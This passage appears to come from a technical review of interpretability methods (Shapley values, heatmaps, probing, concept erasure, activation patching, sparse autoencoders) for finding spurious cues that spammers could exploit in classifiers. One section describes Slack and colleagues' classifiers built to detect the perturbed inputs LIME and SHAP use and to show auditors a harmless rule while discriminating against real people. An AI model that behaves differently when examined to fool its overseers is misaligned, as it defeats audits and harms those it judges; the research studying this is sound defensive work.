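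In the example filter, cue $a$ raises the probability by 0.684 if it is added first and by 0.046 if it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is also 0.365. A spammer who types $a$ into a message with neither cue raises the probability by the full 0.684, nearly twice the Shapley value.

### Equal shares, different weaknesses

A cue's share can differ much more from its value to an attacker. Suppose one filter accepts messages that contain $a$ or $b$, and another accepts only messages that contain both.

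| Cues in the message | Output of "a or b" | Output of "a and b" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Only $b$ | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An analyst runs SHAP on a legitimate message that contains both cues, $a$ and $b$. In the "or" filter, $a$ raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added before $b$ and changes nothing if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In the "and" filter, $a$ raises the output from 0 to 1 only if it is added after $b$, so its value is again 0.5. The same goes for $b$. The two filters therefore get identical explanations, but a spammer who adds only $a$ to a message with neither cue gets it past the "or" filter and not the "and" filter.

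With two features, a cue's Shapley value is the average of two editing tests: adding the cue to an input with neither, and removing it from an input with both. Only the adding test matters for an attacker who adds cues. If $a$ costs 0.01 to fake and $b$ costs 2, the attacker pays 0.01 to get past the "or" filter and 2.01 to get past the "and" filter.

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use a variant that keeps the two situations apart. It gives each feature only what it adds alone, $v(\{a\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and reports the rest as an interaction:

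$$\Phi_{ab} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

In the "or" filter, each cue gets 1 and the interaction gets −1, while in the "and" filter, each cue gets 0 and the interaction gets 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives half the interaction to each cue, so every cue gets 1/2 in both filters and the difference is lost. Keeping the interactions separate is easy for two features, but thirty features have 435 pairs, and some cues work only in larger groups.

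Attribution also depends on which message the analyst explains. On the spammer's original message, which contains neither $a$ nor $b$, SHAP and integrated gradients assign both cues zero attribution because neither differs from the baseline. LIME can't score them because it only removes words that are present. To find cues a spammer might add, the analyst has to explain messages that already contain them.

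### The copyright tag

Attribution owes much of its reputation to a classifier that recognised horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed heatmaps for many pictures and had software group the similar ones. In one group of horse pictures, the bright area was a copyright tag. The classifier had been reading the tag instead of looking at the horse. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for unintended signals.)

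Nobody had planted or suspected this cue, so the case is evidence that attribution can find something new. Grouping the heatmaps helped because a person can look through a few groups but not thousands of pictures. The cue was also easy to spot, since a tag is visible, occupies a small area, and clearly isn't part of a horse.

### Planted cues in X-rays and dog pictures

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations also work when the analyst doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers to estimate bone maturity from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. Unlike the normal models, each "spurious" model relied on a planted cue (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background).

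They then compared heatmaps from four methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of a picture) and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals). The similarity score they used is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

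| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Good result | Guided backpropagation | Other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Spurious model on tagged images; ideal map marking only the tag | High | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, both on untagged images | Low | 0.75 | 0.35–0.39 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, both on tagged images | Low | 0.68 | 0.51–0.55 |
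| False alarm against the ideal | Normal model on tagged images; ideal map | Low | 0.61 | 0.46–0.56 |

When the images contained the tag, the spurious model's heatmaps marked it fairly well, but the normal model's heatmaps often marked it too. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.71 against the ideal map when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. An analyst who trusted those heatmaps would have concluded that both models relied on the tag. Guided backpropagation marked a known tag best but was also the most prone to false alarms.

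The "cause for concern" measure simulates an analyst who has never seen the cue and so explains ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail here, but the figures are less clear-cut, because three of the methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the two models. However, a developer rarely has a clean model to compare with, and two models trained separately may give different heatmaps anyway. More importantly, no heatmap of an untagged image can mark the tag. For the blurred background, all four methods struggled even on images that contained the cue.

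Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them and raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It also required the analyst to start from an image containing the cue.

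In a study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
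|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Heatmaps made people more doubtful of it, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, while the normal model's rating stayed at 4. But a 3 is noncommittal, and a security team that is undecided about a filter will probably deploy it.

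### Planted words in text

Attribution seems to work better for single words, if the analyst picks the right method. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In some datasets, one invented word determined the label. In others, the label depended on a pair of words, either because one counted only when the other was present or because their order mattered. The researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on the mixed data. When only the invented words determined the label, these models classified at least 99.7% of new texts correctly, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. The models trained on the mixed data were therefore relying on the invented words, so a good attribution method should rank those words first.

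Both models represent each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the analyst has to reduce to one score. The table shows the share of the planted words that each method ranked at the top. The ranges cover the three source datasets and, for pairs, both kinds of rule.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
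| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, gradient length found nearly every planted word, while the gradient's mean missed more than half, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. For the LSTM, gradient length often found only one word of a pair. The figures for integrated gradients use a baseline of "mask" or "unknown" symbols. With a different baseline and probabilities instead of raw scores, integrated gradients found as few as 10% of the planted words in BERT.

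A developer checking a real model has no known correct attributions to help choose among these methods, which can give opposite results. In one film review, gradient length ranked the word "eastwood" highest, while LIME and gradient times input ranked it lowest. Gradient length also has no sign, so it can't show which label a word favours. Both a spammer choosing words to add and a defender trying to predict those words would want that information.

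Bastings and colleagues planted cues that completely determined the label, which are easier to find than a word that only makes a label more likely. Their setup resembles some natural shortcuts, though. They cite earlier work in which BERT models trained on film reviews largely ignored the rest of the text when it contained an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10", which anyone can type.

### Why a score may reveal nothing about nearby changes

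*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients have a more fundamental problem than poor settings, though poor settings could still explain why methods disagree. Both methods are complete, meaning that the features' shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

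A complete attribution method can hide how a model behaves near the input, because its scores depend on the model's output at a distant baseline. For example, two models might each have one feature, with baseline $x = 0$ and input $x = 1$. The first is $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But increasing $x$ slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

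The general theorem concerns an analyst who uses the score to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether small changes in a feature affect the output. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering yes, and specificity is the chance of correctly answering no, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing already achieves this, with 0.5 for both. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to change their behavior away from the input, which ordinary neural networks are. For small enough changes, the plain gradient is enough to answer the same question perfectly.

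Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the result for the least favourable model also matters for models that training produces in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attribution scores with what happened when they changed one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the test treated each pixel as a separate feature, so it is weak evidence about whether a heatmap can mark a whole tag.

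The theorem applies to features with many possible values, such as call length or account age. It does not cover features with only two values, such as whether a word is present, but the "or" and "and" filters show that attribution can mislead there too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) goes further and argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions when the features in one group are correlated. It proposes scoring whole groups instead.

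Bilodeau and colleagues' own advice is to state the question exactly and then query the model. To find out whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when a feature moves by up to $\delta$, the analyst tries $n$ random values. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit, this never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

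With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. Testing ten features together raises the number of queries to roughly 20,000. This method is the editing test with a guarantee, and an attacker who can query the classifier freely can also run it.

### Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

The supplier of a classifier may also want to mislead the analyst. Slack and colleagues consider a company that wants approval for a discriminatory model. LIME and SHAP learn about a model from altered copies of real inputs, and the copies look unnatural. A 30-year-old with the prison record of a 60-year-old is an example. Slack and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise such copies and combined it with two decision rules:

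$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The discriminatory rule $f$ decided by race or gender alone, and the harmless rule $\psi$ used harmless features. Real people got decisions from $f$, while LIME and SHAP mostly received outputs from $\psi$. The researchers tested this on data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants, and report that the explanations no longer flagged race or gender as important.

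This requires control of the classifier, so a spammer can't do it, but it matters to a bank that buys a fraud model and relies on the vendor's explanations.

### Newer methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers report better detection than Adebayo and colleagues found. They differ in how much the analyst has to know beforehand, and in two of them the researchers tested their methods on cues they had planted.

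*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that computes a statistic over a whole dataset instead of relying on inspection of single heatmaps. OSCAR uses three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one that predicts the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. It divides every heatmap into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then measures whether the same regions are important to the audited model and the attribute model, after subtracting what the balanced model explains.

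The analyst has to name the attribute in advance and have labels for it. Achara and colleagues also created the correlation themselves. For one test, they chose 10,000 photographs of faces in which, with 50 exceptions, the blond people were women and the others were men. The correlation between the two models' region ranks was 0.96 for one network design and 0.85 for another. As the researchers added exceptions, this rank correlation fell and eventually became negative, while in chest X-rays it fell towards zero.

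Two models can favor the same region for different reasons, so this statistic alone doesn't prove reliance. A further experiment is more persuasive. Reducing the influence of the suspicious regions inside one face classifier raised its worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. The same treatment barely helped on X-rays, and for one network it slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. OSCAR's main advantage over ordinary heatmaps is that nobody has to see the cue, which matters for cues like a patient's sex in an X-ray. However, it requires aligned images, which rules out most pictures in a moderation queue.

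*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measures a classifier's reliance on a concept without using labels. The user types the concept's name, such as "smiling", and a model that matches pictures with descriptions finds the 50 images that fit best and locates the concept in each. The software then covers that area and records how far the classifier's probability falls. The score is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so concepts with inconsistent effects rank lower.

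Tokas and colleagues did not plant any features, but the user still has to think of the concept to test. They checked the scores against a reference ranking of concepts for three face classifiers. The rank correlations were 0.42 to 0.62, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. On everyday scenes, the correlations were lower, at 0.26 to 0.34. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers also covered parts of images to produce the reference ranking, though they ran another experiment to address this. Of ten image-captioning models, nine had a tie among the 20 objects that most encouraged male words, and seven had a cake among the 20 that most encouraged female words.

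Covering a concept tests how the classifier responds without it, so the method can miss a cue when other evidence keeps the classifier confident. It also can't test cues that have no location to cover, such as lighting.

The variant of Shapley values that separates "or" from "and" comes from Counterfactual Modality Attribution, a method for classifiers that read an image and a text together. It doesn't require the analyst to guess the cue. Hasić and colleagues use image and text generators to find small changes that alter the prediction, then measure how much of the difference comes from the image, the text and their interaction. A prediction is suspicious if this split is unusual for that classifier. The small changes then show the analyst what to look at.

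The researchers planted the cues: a mark in the corner of some digit images, a line naming a site added to some text records, and a hospital marker on 6% of a set of chest X-rays. With the threshold set to flag the most unusual tenth, the method flagged every prediction that followed an image cue and 74% of those that followed the text cue, with no false alarms. These rates come from groups of at most 15 inputs, each tested three times. The reference population also included four examples of each planted cue. An existing method, InterSHAP, separated the suspicious predictions from the others almost as well, but the new method was much better at locating the image cues. Its changes overlapped the hospital marker by 84%, compared with 15% for the best alternative.

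The method looks for unusual predictions, so a cue that the classifier uses all the time would look normal, as Hasić and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious gap for a spam filter, because its most exploitable words may be the ones that appear in most legitimate mail.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) return to the case where the cue is missing from the image being examined. They added a red square to the corner of training pictures of sheep but not of cows. The model learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. In one such picture, Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, highlighted the sheep, which gave no sign that the missing square had caused the error.

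The method first looks for the training images that most affected the prediction. It computes how the model's parameters would have to change to reduce the error on the test image, does the same for each training image, and measures how closely the directions of the two changes agree. It then makes a heatmap of the training image, marking the pixels that most affect this agreement. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the heatmap marked the square.

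In a separate check on small photographs, the researchers kept only the 20% of pixels that the method ranked highest in a training image, blanked out the rest, and trained the model on that image for one more step. The error on the test image fell by 0.08 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, it rose by 0.08. The method therefore finds pixels that matter for learning.

The researchers knew about the red square, but the method doesn't depend on that knowledge. A person still has to look at the training image and realise that the square is irrelevant, which would be much harder if the irrelevant feature were a blurred background. The analyst also needs the training data and a prediction worth investigating. Bacha and George started from a picture that the model had misclassified. To get a similar example, a spam team would often have to wait until a spam message had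 reached someone's inbox.

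## Probing and altering a model's internal representations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's list. A developer with access to the network can read the activations to find out what information they carry, and change them to test whether the output depends on that information. This works even for cues such as writing style or lighting, which a heatmap can't mark because they have no fixed place in the input.

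### What a successful probe shows

To build a probe, the developer runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activations $x$ at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a property of the inputs from those activations. Fomin built such a probe for malicious prompts. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum, $w'x + b$. If it can separate messages with a friendly greeting from those without one, that layer carries information about greetings, though the later layers may not use it.

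A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every distinct word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on this control task.

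| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally accurate, but the large one could have done nearly as well on meaningless labels, so its accuracy is poor evidence of what ELMo represents.

Control tasks, which give each word a random label, are a flawed check on probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one label in a control task, so the task is unlike real language and easy to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe came out as the least selective on this check, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks but adapt them to whatever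 the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning instead of by word. A spam team whose examples of friendly greetings came from a few senders could assign random labels by sender.

### Erasing a direction

To test whether the later layers use a property, the developer can remove it from the activations and let the network finish its computation. A linear probe's weights define a direction. If $w$ is that direction scaled to length 1, this projection removes everything that lies along it:

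$$x_{\text{new}} = x - (w'x)\,w$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $x = (3, 1)$, and the probe for greetings has the direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $w'x = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$, and

$$x_{\text{new}} = (3, 1) - 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, -1.08)$$

The probe's weighted sum is now 0 for this message and every other, so it can no longer detect greetings.

If the next layer computes $0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$, its result is 1.8 both before and after the projection, so that layer doesn't use the direction, however accurate the probe was. If it computes $x_1$, its result falls from 3 to 1.44. This doesn't prove that the layer uses greetings, because $x_1$ might represent the length of the message. If long messages more often contain a greeting, the probe's direction will point partly towards length, and erasing it will remove some information about length too.

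One projection is seldom enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeated the step:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations so that this probe no longer works.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and continue until probes do no better than always guessing the most common value.
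4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and compare its output with the original.

This procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), can remove hundreds of directions, which might damage any network, whatever those directions encode. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. They also retrained the final part of the network with the erased property restored as an extra input, to check whether performance recovered.

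One experiment erased properties from BERT's internal representations just before the model predicts words. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before the erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
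| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy, so the information was present but unused at that stage. When they hid the word from BERT, erasing the same property lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, so whether a network uses a property also depends on the task. They also report that probe accuracy was unrelated to the effect of erasure, but they compared only six properties.

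The large effects are less secure. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did. For the 45 parts of speech, accuracy was 14.6% after removing the property and 4.9% after removing random directions. Both procedures removed 765 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at each word, so almost nothing was left.

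### Erasing in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated projections with a formula. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the property. It is therefore enough to make those averages equal, and their method does so with the smallest possible change to the activations, on average:

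$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated. $P$ keeps only the directions that are then correlated with the property, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the property. For a property with two values, such as whether a greeting is present, this removes one direction. For 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 directions, while INLP removed 360.

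Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that LEACE passed the control that INLP had failed. Erasing the 45 parts of speech with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 71%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 94%. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but the true effect is closer to 23 points than to the 80 or so that INLP suggested.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose an activation is always 0 in messages without a greeting, and equally often +1 or −1 in messages with one. The activation averages 0 in both groups, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but a later layer can square it to detect perfectly whether a message has a greeting.

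Averages can also be equal overall and still differ within a class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes LEACE's global guarantee from one that holds separately within each class of the main task. This may explain a result of Belrose and colleagues, who erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. In many professions, a classifier that predicts profession had recognised one gender better than the other, and erasure shrank the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158. This kind of leak would help a spammer, because a cue that still distinguishes some spam from other spam can help a message get through.

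Some properties can't be meaningfully erased. A person's occupation, for example, can change but has no natural "absent" value. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to its medical data, where a symptom can be absent.

### Replacing activations

Instead of erasing information, the developer can swap in activations from another input. The procedure needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The developer runs the network on the second input and stores its activations. They then run it on the first, replace one component's activation $a$ with the stored value $a^*$, and measure the change in some output $m$:

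$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a^*) - m(x)$$

In this example, $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A large effect means the component helps carry the difference between singular and plural. Repeating the test for each component shows where in the network this information travels.

### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used replacement to trace a shortcut from the word that triggers it to the model's decision. They planted one actor's name in some positive film reviews and another's in some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify the reviews. Only 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews contained a planted name. The table shows the share of test reviews the model classified correctly, averaged over four training runs.

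| Review | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review containing the name linked to the wrong label. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and one in five of those had the opposite label.

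To find the responsible components, the researchers swapped the planted name for a random one of the same length and gender, and replaced activations one component at a time. Three attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, mattered most. All three were in the last two layers. They received information mainly from components that process each word separately, especially the one in the first layer. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that this early component retrieves information about the name, and the late heads copy it to the position where the model gives its answer. The heads therefore push the model towards a label based on the name alone.

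To test this account, the researchers gave the model reviews with a random name and replaced only the activations on this route with those for the negative actor. This reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so a good part of the shortcut runs through components they didn't identify.

Switching off the heads reduced the average damage caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than a point. This reduction may understate the heads' contribution, because later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

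The study also introduced Head-based Token Attribution, which traces the influence of attention heads back to individual words. It multiplies each head's attention to a word by how strongly that word's activations favour one label, then adds up the results for the most influential heads. The method separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME did, with a wider gap between the two groups' scores, and it needed one run of the model per review instead of 3,000. It was also better than LIME at finding an unplanted shortcut, ratings such as "4/10". But when a model draws on a whole sentence, it may store its conclusion at the final full stop, which the method would then mark as important.

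### Splitting activations into readable features

Probing and erasure require the developer to name a property first, and single activations rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, which Fomin used to look for features tied to particular datasets, tries to solve both problems. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of many directions $v_i$, with most coefficients $f_i$ equal to zero for any one input:

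$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error left by the sum. Each direction counts as a feature, and a person can often work out what it means by reading the texts where its coefficient is largest.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used autoencoder features to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. They trained the classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy and selected the 67 most important. They read the texts that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the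 classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing 55 individual neurons instead raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them. The autoencoder method needed no examples of male nurses or female professors, which is an advantage when such examples don't exist. However, the researchers had created the correlation themselves, so they knew which features to suspect. Gender is also easier to recognise as irrelevant than, for example, a turn of phrase in spam. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of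 the variation in the activations unexplained, and other cues could remain there.

Later evidence is mixed. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned the experiment into a benchmark and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders. For most designs, larger autoencoders were worse at removing a cue, probably because a broad feature such as gender had split into many narrow ones and zeroing a fixed number of them left the rest active. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size, but its advantage disappeared on a smaller language model. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better cue removal on that smaller model after a change in how the autoencoder learns.

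Other results cast doubt on the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with some parts left at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones at locating concepts and editing a model's behaviour. Success on those tests therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same image model from different random starting points and matched their features. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect as removing its match in only 12% to 70% of cases, depending on the setting, so a developer who retrains the autoencoder may get a different list of suspect features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight features of an image classifier one at a time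 and never changed the predicted class. Those features may be unimportant, or the remaining features may have kept the classifier confident, as happened when testers deleted single words from film reviews.

Simpler tools often do as well as sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that autoencoders at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but that simple baselines gave similar results. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data, linear probes beat autoencoders. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. A probe is the better first choice when the developer can name the cue, while an autoencoder is more useful for suggesting cues to test.

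### How reliable are these interventions?

An intervention can leave some of the property behind, or damage other information along with it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both faults with separate probes that played no part in the intervention. Completeness is how close the probe's prediction for the target property comes to the goal. If the goal is to change "singular" to "plural", the probe should predict plural with probability 1. If the goal is to remove number altogether, it should give 0.5 to each. Selectivity here is how little the predictions for other properties change, which is different from Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

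$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity is low if either is low, so an intervention that does nothing scores 0 if its completeness is 0, even though it is perfectly selective.

The test used sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to choose "locks" or "lock". The target property was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to leave alone was the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). These are the scores in BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting:

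| Method | Change | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets the other value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets the other value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but it changes the activations to encode the opposite value of a feature instead of removing the feature. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, but no method was reliable in every layer.

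Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because it creates activations that no sentence could produce. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence, but removing number altogether would leave a noun that is neither singular nor plural, which English doesn't have. The probes used for measurement were not trained on such activations, so some of the low completeness may come from the probes rather than the erasure. The comparison also leaves out LEACE.

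More recent work has improved on these scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies similar measures to Llama-3-8B and a small Pythia model, and reports perfect completeness for its new method and higher reliability than competing methods on most tests. *MUtE* (2026) addresses the conceptual problem and shows that, given an ideal predictor of the property, the best possible erasure also defines a way to change one value of the property into another.

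*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) points out that erasing a property tests whether it is necessary, while setting it to a new value tests what effect it has. For padded spam, setting the property to "present" in the activations of blocked messages is a better test than erasing it from those of legitimate mail, just as adding a word is a better test than deleting one.

### From a direction to a price

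An attacker can't set an internal direction. They can only change the input, and the effect on the direction depends on which change they make. Suppose that raising the activations by one unit along a direction raises a filter's score by $s$ points. A change $k$ to the message costs $p_k$ and moves the activations by $a_k$ units along that direction. If the change has no other effect on the score, each point costs the attacker

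$$\frac{p_k}{a_k\,s}$$

Internal experiments measure $s$, which is the same for every change that works through this direction, so $s$ can't show which change is cheapest. Suppose the direction represents something like "trusted sender" and $s = 2$ points per unit. A friendly phrase that costs 0.01 and moves the activations by 0.3 units costs about 0.017 per point. An old account that costs 20 and moves them by 1.5 units costs about 6.67 per point, 400 times as much. If only the old account moved the activations along this direction, the filter could rely on the direction heavily without much risk.

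Editing a model's activations can produce values that no real message would, so an attacker may be unable to reproduce any large change in output that results. Changing a real message also tends to shift the activations along several directions at once, so the developer has to run the complete filter on the changed message to see the total effect.

Testing on inputs also helps a company choose between filters, because it can add the same greeting to the messages it runs through each one. A direction in one filter's internal representations has no exact counterpart in another's. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that earlier methods intervene inside the model they explain, and edits inputs instead so that it can compare independently trained detectors.

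To find input changes that might correspond to a direction, a developer can read the messages that activate it most and look for what they share, as Marks and colleagues did with their features. The developer can then measure that property's spurious score on real spam and find out how hard it is to fake.

The actor-name study already has most of these figures. Replacing the name in negative reviews with the positive actor's lowered the model's accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%, so at least 52% of the reviews it had classified correctly changed to "positive". An attacker could easily type a different name, but the main obstacle would be finding the right one, since the planted names appeared in so few of the training reviews.

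## Whether these diagnoses predict successful attacks

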